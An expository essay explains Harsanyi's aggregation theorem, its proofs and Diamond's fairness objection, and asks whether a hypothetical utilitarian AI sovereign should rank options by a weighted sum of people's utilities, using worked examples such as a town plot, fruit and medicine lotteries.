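# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem as a basis for utilitarian AI sovereigns

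## The proposal and the utility theory it uses

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics and moral philosophy about how to combine many people's preferences into a single ranking. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Philosophers know it mainly as an argument for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best option is the one with the greatest total well-being. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since used it to argue that a very powerful AI acting for a whole population should choose by adding up people's utilities, the numbers that represent how each person ranks the options.

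### An AI that governs

The usual name for such an AI, a "sovereign", comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts possible advanced AIs into types. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts in the world on its own, in pursuit of goals that may be broad and very long-range. Taken literally, this definition includes even an AI with an ordinary office job, provided it works autonomously, as a remark in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* points out. The argument from Harsanyi concerns an AI that acts on its own judgement and has enough power to govern. No such system exists. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) called superintelligent AI a "speculative prospect", and an AI sovereign of this kind would also need political power.

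Whoever commands a genie can settle disputes as they arise, but a sovereign does not come back for instructions, so its designers would have to decide beforehand what it should do when people want incompatible things. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask whose values a powerful decision-making machine should serve. They consider several individuals, companies or states who are thinking of building one agent to act for all of them. Each will want to know how much the agent will favour the others. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be, so far as those wishes agree. Better information would end disputes that rest on a mistake, but two well-informed people can still want different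 buildings on the same piece of land.

Harsanyi's theorem offers a rule for such cases. The argument that leads to it has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty.
2. The AI's preferences obey the same axioms.
3. The AI respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the AI, and if everyone is indifferent between two options, the AI is indifferent as well.

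The AI therefore ranks options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. It acts as if it multiplied each person's utility by a fixed weight for that person and added up the results.

Harsanyi proved that the conclusion follows from the premises, and Mennen (2013) restated those premises for AI in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject at least one premise. It is harder to tell how much the conclusion commits anyone to, because that depends on the meaning of "utility", which this theory uses in a narrow technical sense.

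### How to measure a preference

Expected utility theory deals with lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Most everyday choices are lotteries in this sense. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives the example of an umbrella. If sun and rain are equally likely, a person who carries an umbrella will stay dry, while a person who leaves it at home has an even chance of getting wet.

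Economists often use the theory to describe how people actually choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* covers its use as an account of how people ought to choose. People depart from the theory in laboratory experiments, so premise 1 is false as a description of everyone alive, and its defenders need it to be about the preferences people would have if they were rational. Premise 2 does not face this problem in the same way, because the AI's designers would choose its preferences.

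In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that the theory follows from a few conditions on a person's preferences. The usual modern version has four. The first, *completeness*, is that given any two lotteries, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The second, *transitivity*, is that if she ranks one lottery at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she ranks the first at least as high as the third. The third, *independence*, is that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it when the same chance of a third lottery is mixed into both. For example, if she prefers tea to coffee, she should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water, because the tosses differ only in what she gets on heads.

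The last axiom, *continuity*, rules out outcomes so good or so terrible that no odds could balance them. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C. Then a gamble between A and C must be better than B if the chance of A is high enough, and worse if it is low enough. Someone who would keep B rather than gamble on A at any risk of C, however small, violates this axiom. The theory also assumes that only overall probabilities matter, so a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final chances.

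These conditions contain no numbers, so utilities are assigned by a separate procedure, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain with fruit but which works equally well for a planning decision. Suppose a town has one vacant plot that could become a park, a library or a car park. Ann, a resident, likes the park best and the car park least, so the park is assigned 1 and the car park 0. To find the number for the library, we offer her a choice between the library for certain and a gamble that yields the park with probability *p* and the car park otherwise. She takes the gamble when *p* is 0.99 and the library when *p* is 0.05. At some probability in between, she is indifferent between the two. If that probability is 0.7, the library's utility for Ann is 0.7.

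From this one figure it is possible to work out how she must rank lotteries that nobody has asked her about. Take an even chance of the park or the library. Since Ann thinks the library exactly as good as a 70% chance of the park, she can swap the one for the other inside the lottery without making it better or worse; the independence axiom is the main support for this step. She now has a 50% chance of the park outright, and a 50% chance of a gamble that yields the park 70% of the time. Altogether the park has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, with the car park as the only alternative, so the lottery's utility is 0.85. Multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding gives the same result: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. That quantity is the lottery's expected utility. For a lottery *L* with outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

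EU(*L*) = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ),

and a person who obeys the axioms always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Numbers *u* with this property are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, or vNM utilities for short.

Expected utility differs from expected money. A woman with savings of $1,000 may refuse to stake them on a 20% chance of $10,000, although the gamble is worth $2,000 on average, without breaking any axiom. Her refusal implies only that, on her utility scale, $1,000 lies more than a fifth of the way from nothing to $10,000. Her utilities already reflect her caution about risk, so a theorist does not need to allow for it separately. The procedure also did not involve asking Ann how happy the library would make her.

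### The arbitrary zero and unit

The utilities of 1 for the park and 0 for the car park were arbitrary choices. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by 10 and add 3, the park has 13, the library 10 and the car park 3. The library still has a higher utility than a gamble with a 60% chance of the park and a 40% chance of the car park. On the old scale, the library has 0.7 and the gamble 0.6, and on the new scale, the library has 10 and the gamble 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 3 = 9.

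The same holds for every lottery. Let *v*(*x*) = *a* × *u*(*x*) + *b*, where *a* is any positive number and *b* is any number. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to one, its expected utility on the new scale is *a* times its old expected utility, plus *b*. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant preserves the order of any two quantities, so *u* and *v* represent the same preferences. Similarly, if one day is warmer than another in Celsius, it is also warmer in Fahrenheit. No choice Ann could make would be evidence for one utility scale over the other.

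But only changes to the zero point and the unit preserve Ann's preferences over gambles. They keep the ratios between utility differences the same, so the library is seven tenths of the way from the car park to the park on both of her scales. Squaring her original utilities would keep the three options in order, at 1, 0.49 and 0, but the 60% gamble would now beat the library, which contradicts what she told us.

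The same arithmetic allows utilities above 1 or below 0. Suppose Ann prefers a botanical garden to the park, and considers the park exactly as good as an 80% chance of the garden and a 20% chance of the car park. The garden's utility is then 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 on her first scale. So the theory doesn't require a best or worst possible outcome, and the outcomes assigned 0 and 1 are only reference points.

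### From one person to many

Premise 3 combines two principles named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. According to *ex ante Pareto*, if everyone prefers one lottery to another before anyone knows the outcome, the decision maker must prefer it too. According to *Pareto indifference*, if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the decision maker must be indifferent too. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a stronger form of ex ante Pareto, which also applies when a lottery is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Pareto indifference is weak on its own. An AI that ranked all lotteries in the opposite order to a unanimous population would satisfy it, since the AI would still be indifferent whenever everyone was.

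"Ex ante" means beforehand, and the timing matters because people can all favour a gamble that is bound to leave one of them worse off. Two friends with one concert ticket, for example, might both prefer tossing a coin for it to selling it and splitting the small proceeds. Ex ante Pareto requires the decision maker to choose the toss. Critch and Russell use a closely related idea, the Pareto-optimal policy. This is a plan of action for the AI that cannot be changed to raise one person's expected utility without lowering someone else's.

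A *social welfare function* is a rule by which a decision maker ranks options for a whole group. Harsanyi took the concept from the economist Abram Bergson. The Pareto school had criticized the older view of welfare as a sum of measurable and comparable utilities, and Bergson recommended a much looser concept, in which each person chooses the form of the function according to their own ethical or political judgements. One person might rank options by total utility and another by how the worst-off person fares, but the three premises remove most of that freedom.

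Adding a second resident, Bob, shows how. Bob likes the car park best and the park least, and he thinks the library is as good as a 60% chance of the car park and a 40% chance of the park. Suppose there is also an option to leave the plot empty, which has a utility of 0.3 for both Ann and Bob. Suppose too that an AI scores each outcome by the lower of their two utilities and maximises the expected score, as premise 2 permits. The park scores 0 because of Bob, the car park scores 0 because of Ann, and the empty plot scores 0.3. A coin toss between the park and the car park has an expected score of 0, so the AI prefers to leave the plot empty. Yet the toss gives Ann and Bob an expected utility of 0.5 each, so both of them would rather have the toss. A weighted sum with positive weights can never produce this result, because when everyone's expected utility goes up, so does the total. The surprising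 part of the theorem is that only a weighted sum satisfies its premises.

But adding utilities requires a common scale, and each person's vNM utility has its own arbitrary zero and unit. The table shows the three buildings, without the empty plot, first with Ann's and Bob's original utilities and then after a change of unit that alters neither person's preferences.

| Use of the plot | Ann | Bob | Sum | Sum with Bob's utilities × 10 | Sum with Ann's utilities × 10 |
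|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Library | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| Car park | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The library has the highest total in the first sum, the car park in the second and the park in the third. The ranking depends on the units of each person's utilities but not on the zeros, since adding 3 to all of Bob's utilities would raise every total by 3. To fix the units, someone has to make an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's, and neither Ann's nor Bob's choices among lotteries contain such a judgement.

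Multiplying Bob's utilities by 10 has the same effect as giving him a weight of 10. Because any weight can be built into the scale of a person's utilities in this way, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk can drop the weights and say that the plain sum is correct on some scales. In the example, the AI builds the library if Bob's weight is between 0.5 and 1.75 times Ann's, the park if it is lower, and the car park if it is higher. It satisfies all three premises in each case.

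## Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 and its proof

In a note in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi explains that by "social" preferences he meant one person's judgements about what is good for society. He described his postulates as value judgements about value judgements because they restrict the form these judgements can take. In the argument about AI, the AI's ranking of lotteries replaces this person's.

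### The statement

Take a fixed, finite population of *n* people and a finite set of outcomes. The outcomes have to be detailed. For the philosopher Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, each one settles everything that matters to the well-being of anyone in the population. Every person ranks all the lotteries over these outcomes, the AI ranks them too, and they all work with the same stated probabilities. Let *U*₁ to *U*ₙ be the people's vNM utilities and *W* the AI's. If all these rankings obey the axioms of expected utility theory and the AI satisfies Pareto indifference, then there are numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and *b* such that, for every outcome *x*,

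*W*(*x*) = *a*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*) + *b*.

The numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the weights. The constant *b* adds the same amount to every outcome, so it never affects a choice. The equation also holds for lotteries, with expected utilities in place of utilities.

An AI could violate this equation by caring about something no person cares about. Suppose it prefers to keep a remote island free of rats, but everyone in the population is indifferent. Pareto indifference directly rules out that preference, as Harsanyi intended. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote his refusal to give weight to "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values".

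An AI could also care only about people's utilities but combine them in some other way, for example by multiplying Ann's by Bob's or by considering only the lower of the two. The premises rule this out too, but the reason is much less obvious. The proof relies repeatedly on swapping equally good prospects inside a lottery, the same step that gave Ann's utility for an even chance of the park or the library. Harsanyi took the axiom that allows this swap from a 1950 paper by the economist Jacob Marschak and thought it decisive for measuring utility.

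### The proof, with fruit

The simplest proof needs Ann's outcome to change while Bob's stays the same, which is impossible with a single plot of land because they have to live with the same building. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead give Ann and Bob one piece of fruit each. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Suppose Ann's utility for an apple is 0.8 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.5. We want to work out how good it is, on the AI's scale, for Ann to get an apple and Bob a strawberry.

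The AI's scale also needs two reference points. Let bananas for both people have social utility 1 and coconuts for both have social utility 0. By the stronger form of ex ante Pareto, the AI ranks every other way of handing out the fruit between these two. So there is some probability *x* at which the AI is indifferent between handing out the apple and the strawberry for certain and a gamble that gives both people bananas with probability *x* and both people coconuts otherwise. The social utility of handing out the apple and the strawberry is then *x*.

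Now toss a fair coin, and compare two lotteries that depend on it.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated lottery | Ann: apple, Bob: strawberry | Ann: coconut, Bob: coconut |
| Anti-correlated lottery | Ann: apple, Bob: coconut | Ann: coconut, Bob: strawberry |

In both lotteries Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Ann and Bob are therefore indifferent between the lotteries, and by Pareto indifference the AI must be too. Some egalitarians reject this step because the anti-correlated lottery is certain to leave one person worse off than the other.

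Next, we assign a social utility to each result of the anti-correlated lottery. On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with an 80% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of a coconut. Bob gets a coconut either way, so he is also indifferent to the AI swapping Ann's apple for that gamble. Since both are indifferent, the AI must be too. For the AI, the result on heads is therefore exactly as good as an 80% chance of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and a 20% chance of coconuts for both.

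Suppose the AI considers the outcome "Ann: banana, Bob: coconut" as good as a 60% chance of bananas for both. That outcome then has social utility 0.6, and the result on heads has social utility 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the outcome "Ann: coconut, Bob: banana" has social utility 0.4, the result on tails likewise has social utility 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Everything now comes down to chances of bananas for both. The anti-correlated lottery is as good as a chance of 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.34. The correlated lottery is as good as a chance of 0.5 × *x*, because its other result is coconuts for both. Since the AI is indifferent between the two lotteries, 0.5*x* = 0.34, and so *x* = 0.68. With letters in place of numbers,

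*x* = (Ann's weight × Ann's utility) + (Bob's weight × Bob's utility),

where Ann's weight is the social utility of a banana for her and a coconut for Bob, and Bob's weight is the social utility of the reverse. The two weights in this example add up to 1, and they have to. If both people get bananas, their utilities are 1 and 1 and the social utility is also 1, so the formula becomes 1 = Ann's weight + Bob's weight.

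For a larger population, a fair die with one face per person replaces the coin. In the correlated lottery, one face gives everybody their fruit, and every other face gives everybody a coconut. In the anti-correlated lottery, each face gives one person their fruit and everyone else a coconut. With *n* people, each person has a 1 in *n* chance of their fruit in both lotteries, and the same substitutions lead to a sum of *n* terms. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that the argument extends to people with different best and worst outcomes, or with none.

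The addition in the final formula comes from probability theory. Expected utility theory already adds up the possible results of a coin toss, and swapping the correlated lottery for the anti-correlated one puts Ann's good and Bob's good in different results of the toss. The proof therefore doesn't have to assume a way to add Ann's good to Bob's at the start.

Harsanyi's own proof instead depends on the lemma that if one prospect gives everyone, say, 0.3 times the utility that another gives them, its social utility is also 0.3 times as large. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk object that the lemma's meaning is not obvious, but the fruit example helps explain it. We can set everyone's utility, and the AI's, to zero for the outcome in which both people get coconuts. Anyone who gets 0.3 times as much utility from prospect A as from prospect B is then indifferent between A and a gamble with a 30% chance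 of B and a 70% chance of coconuts for both. If everyone is indifferent, the AI is too, so A has 0.3 times the social utility of B.

### A gap in the proof

The fruit proof relies on outcomes like "Ann: apple, Bob: coconut", in which only one person's fortune changes. With a single plot of land, no outcome gives Ann the park and Bob the car park. Harsanyi's proof also required that individual outcomes combine freely, but he did not say so. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Resnik was the first to point this out, in 1983, and Harsanyi made the assumption explicit only in 1992.

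They don't think it matters much, because an ethical theory can consider situations that are merely logically possible. That reply is reasonable for a theory of what is good, but less satisfying for someone designing an AI, who would have to give the AI preferences over combinations of policies that can never occur, just so that the proof works.

The designer can avoid this, because the theorem is true without the assumption. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) proves it with a separating hyperplane, a standard tool from geometry. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin credit two works that predate Resnik's criticism, Domotor (1979) and Border (1981), with showing that Harsanyi did not need a closely related assumption.

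A short proof of this kind appears in a note by Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*. It treats each person's utilities as a list of numbers, with one number per outcome, and each lottery as a list of probabilities. For the town plot, including the option to leave it empty, the lists look like this:

| | Park | Library | Car park | Empty plot | Expected utility, Ann | Expected utility, Bob |
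|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utilities | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | | |
| Bob's utilities | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | | |
| Equal chances | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Shifted chances | 21.3% | 29% | 21.7% | 28% | 0.5 | 0.475 |

The shifted lottery takes 3.7 percentage points from the park and 3.3 from the car park, and gives 4 to the library and 3 to the empty plot. Ann's expected utility stays the same, and so does Bob's. An AI that satisfies Pareto indifference must therefore be indifferent between the two lotteries, which means that

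4*W*(library) + 3*W*(empty plot) = 3.7*W*(park) + 3.3*W*(car park).

Once the AI has social utilities for the three buildings, this equation fixes its social utility for the empty plot. A weighted sum plus a constant also has three free numbers (Ann's weight, Bob's weight and *b*), which can always be chosen to match the AI's utilities for the three buildings. The sum also obeys the equation, so it matches the empty plot too. An AI that scores each outcome by the lower of the two residents' utilities fails the test. Its expected score is 0.225 for the equal chances and 0.258 for the shifted ones, so it prefers the shifted ones even though both residents are indifferent.

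The general proof finds such a shift for any *W* that is not a weighted sum plus a constant. Two lists are perpendicular if multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. Linear algebra lets us split *W* into a part that is a weighted sum plus a constant and a remainder, *r*, that is perpendicular to every person's list of utilities and to a list of ones. We start with equal chances for all outcomes and add a small positive multiple of *r*. The probabilities still add to one, because *r* is perpendicular to the list of ones, and none becomes negative if the multiple is small enough. Nobody's expected utility changes, because *r* is perpendicular to everyone's utilities.

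Everyone is therefore indifferent to the shift. But the expected value of *W* rises by the small multiple times the sum of the squares of the entries in *r*, which is positive unless every entry is zero. So if an AI satisfies Pareto indifference, the remainder is zero and its *W* is a weighted sum plus a constant. The proof only moves probability between outcomes that already exist, but, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, the algebra is less intuitive and the weights may not be unique.

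### The sign and uniqueness of the weights

Pareto indifference alone does not make the weights positive. Hänni points out that an AI whose utility is minus the sum of everyone's utilities satisfies Pareto indifference. In a note in the 1955 paper, Harsanyi explains that formally ruling out negative weights requires one more postulate. In 1991, the economist John Weymark set out what different versions of the Pareto principle imply, and Pivato condenses the results into one theorem in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. In the table, the second and third rows each add a requirement to the row above, and the requirement in the last row can be added to any of the first three.

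| Condition | Weights |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent, so is the AI | Real numbers, possibly negative |
| Semistrong Pareto: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the AI | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto: if, in addition, at least one person prefers it, so does the AI | Positive |
| Independent prospects: for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference | Unique, apart from a common factor |

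The difference between zero and positive weights matters for an AI that governs. An AI that serves Ann and ignores Bob completely satisfies all three premises of the argument in their basic form, with a weight of 0 for Bob. It shares Ann's preferences, so it prefers any option that both of them prefer and is indifferent whenever both are. Strong Pareto excludes this AI, because it would have to side with Bob whenever Ann is indifferent. But an AI could obey strong Pareto and still give Bob a millionth of Ann's weight.

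Independent prospects is a condition on people's preferences and the available outcomes, so it does not restrict the AI. It is much less demanding than free recombination, and the town plot satisfies it even without the empty-plot option. Bob is indifferent between the library and a lottery with a 40% chance of the park and a 60% chance of the car park, since each gives him an expected utility of 0.6, but Ann prefers the library by 0.7 to 0.4. Ann is indifferent between the library and a lottery with a 70% chance of the park and a 30% chance of the car park, since each gives her 0.7, but Bob prefers the library by 0.6 to 0.3. Given Ann's and Bob's utility scales, the AI's ranking of lotteries therefore determines the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's.

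If the park and the car park were the only options, the AI's ranking would not determine a unique set of weights. Bob's utility would always be 1 minus Ann's. An AI with weights of 2 for Ann and 1 for Bob would therefore rank all lotteries the same way as an AI with weights of 3 and 2, or one that ignores Bob. All three would prefer whichever lottery had the higher chance of the park. When the weights are not unique, the rows for semistrong and strong Pareto mean that at least one set of weights with the stated signs fits the AI's ranking.

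### An AI that protects the worse-off

In the town example, an AI that scored outcomes by the lower of Ann's and Bob's utilities left the plot empty, although both would have preferred to toss a coin. Policies X, Y and Z below make it easier to compare that rule with others. One AI again uses the lower utility as its score, another uses the sum of the utilities, and each maximises the expected value of its score.

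| | Ann | Bob | Lower utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy Z | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Coin toss between X and Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The AI that judges each outcome by the lower utility chooses Z, though Ann and Bob each expect 0.5 from the toss and only 0.4 from Z. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns that an AI that departs from the weighted sum can make a choice like this one, which is bad for everyone.

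The AI that adds utilities prefers the toss, with an expected total of 1, to Z, with a total of 0.8. It would have the same preference under any weights that add up to more than zero. If Ann's weight is *a*₁ and Bob's is *a*₂, the toss has an expected value of 0.5(*a*₁ + *a*₂), and Z has a value of 0.4(*a*₁ + *a*₂). With equal weights, the AI is also indifferent between tossing the coin and imposing X, a verdict that Peter Diamond attacked in 1967.

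There is an odd way to describe the AI that looks at the lower utility. On these three policies, and on every lottery over them, it ranks options exactly as the formula

*W* = 2 − 2 × (Ann's utility) − 2 × (Bob's utility)

does. This gives 0 for X, 0 for Y and 0.4 for Z, the same as the AI's own scores. So its utility here does have the form that Harsanyi derived, but with negative weights, and its choices are indistinguishable from those of an AI that wants total utility to be as low as possible. Pareto indifference cannot rule this out, because no two different lotteries over X, Y and Z leave both people indifferent. Ex ante Pareto does rule it out.

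Milder departures from the sum fail in the same way. Suppose an AI adds the square roots of people's utilities, which favours the worse-off less strongly. X and Y each score 1, so the toss does too, but Z scores about 1.26, so the AI again imposes Z against everyone's wishes. Squaring the utilities before adding them produces the opposite mistake. If Z gave each person 0.6 instead of 0.4, both would prefer it to the toss, but the AI would choose the toss because it would score 1 and Z would score 0.72.

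The lower-utility rule still violates a premise if the AI calculates each person's expected utility first and then takes the lower figure. The toss then scores 0.5 and Z scores 0.4, so the AI agrees with Ann and Bob, as premise 3 requires. But X and Y each score 0, so the AI is indifferent between them, yet it strictly prefers a coin toss between the two to either one. This breaks premise 2, because under expected utility theory a mixture of two equally good options must be exactly as good as they are.

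### What the theorem leaves open

In the fruit proof, Ann's weight was 0.6 because the AI already considered a banana for her and a coconut for Bob as good as a 60% chance of bananas for both. The theorem assumes a complete social ranking, and the weights follow from it. If a designer hasn't yet decided how the AI should rank Ann's gains against Bob's, the theorem implies that some weights will describe the decision, but it doesn't help the designer choose their size.

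Philosophers have disagreed about what the theorem implies for interpersonal comparisons of utility, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk summarise the positions. Richard Jeffrey claimed in 1971 that such comparisons can be derived from the theorem, given people's preferences and a social ranking that we judge to be fair. John Broome held in 1987 that the theorem assumes they are possible. Jacob Nebel argued in 2022 that it neither presupposes nor implies them, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree, because the quantities the formula adds up are primarily social utilities. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person has to act as if she compared people's utilities, just as a rational person has to act as if she gave every hypothesis a numerical probability, even when the evidence is too thin to supply one.

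The theorem concerns one set of preferences at a time, so the weights might also change when people's preferences do. If Ann came to like the library less, an AI could adopt completely different weights and still satisfy every premise. The economist Amartya Sen objected that a utilitarian's weights should not depend on the utilities. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered him by proving a version for rules that assign a social ranking to every possible set of vNM utilities. He added the condition that the ranking of two options depends only on the utilities of those two options, and showed that the same weights must then apply to every set of utilities. d'Aspremont and Mongin show that the weights are equal if, in addition, swapping utilities between people does not change the social ranking.

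This seems to supply the missing argument for counting everyone equally, but such a rule uses the utility numbers themselves, not just the preferences they represent. Equal weights therefore mean something only if the units are already comparable. The normalisation rules of later decades try to make them comparable.

The theorem also leaves open what the utilities mean and which preferences they represent. Greaves notes that the sum of vNM utilities gives the utilitarian theory of overall good only if we also assume that each person's vNM scale is the scale of her well-being. Harsanyi acknowledged that people do not always follow the axioms, partly because some of them have a certain "love of danger". He suggested using their "true" preferences in such cases, meaning those they would show with perfect information, logic and care. He also considered using the preferences that people ought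 to have by some ethical standard, but thought this would remove most of the individualism from his postulates. An AI built on either kind of preference might overrule what every living person actually prefers and still satisfy ex ante Pareto.

Finally, someone has to decide who is in the population. The theorem applies to a fixed list of people, each of whom ranks every outcome, so it gives no guidance about policies that change how many people are born. A child who would exist under only one of two policies has no obvious utility for the other. Mathematically, the members need not be people. Hänni's possible applications include countries in the European Union, one person's future selves, rival moral theories and an AI acting for a group of humans, though Hänni warns that it is unclear whether the theorem applies in several of these cases. An AI's designers would have to decide whether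 the list includes children, animals and future generations before the AI could add up anyone's utilities.

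## Equality and fair chances: Diamond's objection of 1967

Harsanyi's theorem rules out any special concern for how utility is shared between people, and egalitarians have attacked its premises for that reason. Diamond (1967) was the first to do so, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's paper. In his example, two people have equal claims to a good that they cannot share. Suppose the good is a single dose of medicine, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other person. Under policy X an AI gives it to Ann, and under policy Y it gives it to Bob. An AI that adds up utilities with equal weights is indifferent between X, Y and a coin toss to decide between them, so it has no reason to toss the coin. Bob might prefer the coin toss to X, because X gives him no chance of getting the medicine.

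Even with unequal weights, an AI that maximises a weighted sum never prefers the toss to both X and Y, because the toss always scores halfway between them.

An AI that considers X and Y equally good but strictly prefers the toss violates the independence axiom. X and the toss both give the medicine to Ann on heads. They differ only on tails, when Ann still gets it under X but Bob gets it under the toss. Since the AI considers X and Y equally good, independence implies that this difference cannot matter. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, acknowledge one defence of the axiom, that exactly one person ends up with the good either way, but add that many people would still prefer the toss because it offers both sides a fair chance.

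### Tossing the coin again

An AI that maximises the lower of the two expected utilities gives up independence and sides with Diamond, since the toss scores 0.5 and X and Y score 0. It also satisfies ex ante Pareto, because anything that raises both expected utilities raises the lower one. (For the strong version, it would have to break ties by looking at the higher figure.)

Suppose the coin lands heads. Giving the medicine to Ann scores 0 and tossing again scores 0.5, so the AI tosses again. The same thing happens after every toss, so nobody ever gets the medicine. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, finds versions of this criticism in the work of Roger Myerson, John Broome and Peter Hammond.

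Epstein and Segal answer that the AI should calculate expected utilities only at a relevant time, here just before the first toss, and let its later decisions depend on what has happened since. Calculated then, a plan to toss again only if Ann wins would give her a 25% chance of the medicine and Bob a 75% chance. That plan scores 0.25 and accepting the first result scores 0.5, so the AI hands over the medicine. But someone has to choose the relevant time. If Bob lost a draw for a flat last year, it isn't obvious whether today's toss should make up for it or start afresh, and an AI that governs for decades would face this question constantly.

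The rule also leads the AI to prefer the toss to policy Z, which gives each person 0.4 for certain, even though it would prefer Z to X if it knew the coin would land heads, and Z to Y if it knew the coin would land tails. Fleurbaey gives a larger example, in which climate change will either benefit the extreme latitudes and harm the low ones, or do the reverse. Either way, well-being ends up much worse distributed than without the change. An AI following this rule considers the change harmless if nobody's expected utility falls, even though it considers both possible results terrible.

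### A rule that favours the toss

Epstein and Segal tried to give up independence without giving up too much else, replacing it with two requirements. The first, *mixture symmetry*, is that if the AI is indifferent between two lotteries, a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second must be as good as the reverse, and likewise for any other uneven split. If the AI has judged that Ann's and Bob's claims are equal, it would be biased to prefer the split that favours Ann.

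The second requirement is *randomisation preference*. If the AI is indifferent between two lotteries, but one person prefers the first and another prefers the second, the AI must strictly prefer a fifty-fifty chance between them to either lottery alone. The requirement does not apply when everyone is indifferent, because fairness is not at stake.

Together with strong Pareto and continuity, these requirements imply that the AI's social welfare function is quadratic. It can contain people's expected utilities, the squares of those expected utilities and the products of pairs of them, each multiplied by a constant. One such rule for Ann and Bob is

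*W* = (Ann's expected utility) + (Bob's expected utility) + (Ann's expected utility × Bob's expected utility).

X and Y each score 1, and the toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. A lottery that gives one of them a one-third chance and the other two-thirds scores about 1.22. The even toss scores highest of all lotteries between X and Y because the product of the two chances is largest when they are equal. The designer still has to choose the constants, and must now decide how much a fair chance is worth as well as how to weigh Ann against Bob.

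Harsanyi did not accept that social decisions could be exempt from independence. In the full title of his working paper *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, published as an article the next year, Harsanyi (1974) asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". He answered no. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) argued that policy decisions in particular are not exempt from the axioms. He also objected that if artificial lotteries have moral value, some highly counterintuitive policies follow. Epstein and Segal call his arguments cogent, although they defend the lotteries.

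The quadratic rule above can produce such a case. Suppose the medicine is worth 1 to Ann but only 0.7 to Bob. Giving it to Ann scores 1, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.175 = 1.025. The AI therefore tosses the coin, although this lowers the expected total benefit from 1 to 0.85. Someone who thinks Bob deserves a chance may accept this reduction, but it is still a loss to the patients.

### Fairness as part of the outcome

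An AI can favour the toss without violating independence if people's utilities include every consideration of fairness, as Broome argued in 1984 that they can. On this view, Bob losing a fair toss is a different outcome from X, even though Ann gets the medicine in both, because the toss gave Bob a chance and X did not. Suppose losing a fair toss has a utility of 0.1 for either person. The toss then scores 1.1 and X scores 1, so an AI that adds up utilities prefers the toss. It breaks no axiom, because the toss no longer leads to X or Y. It also gains nothing by tossing again, since after heads Bob has already had his chance and giving Ann the medicine scores 1.1.

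This works only if a fair chance is good for the person who has it. If Bob cares only about the medicine, his utility is 0 in both cases, and under Pareto indifference the AI cannot add a separate bonus for fairness.

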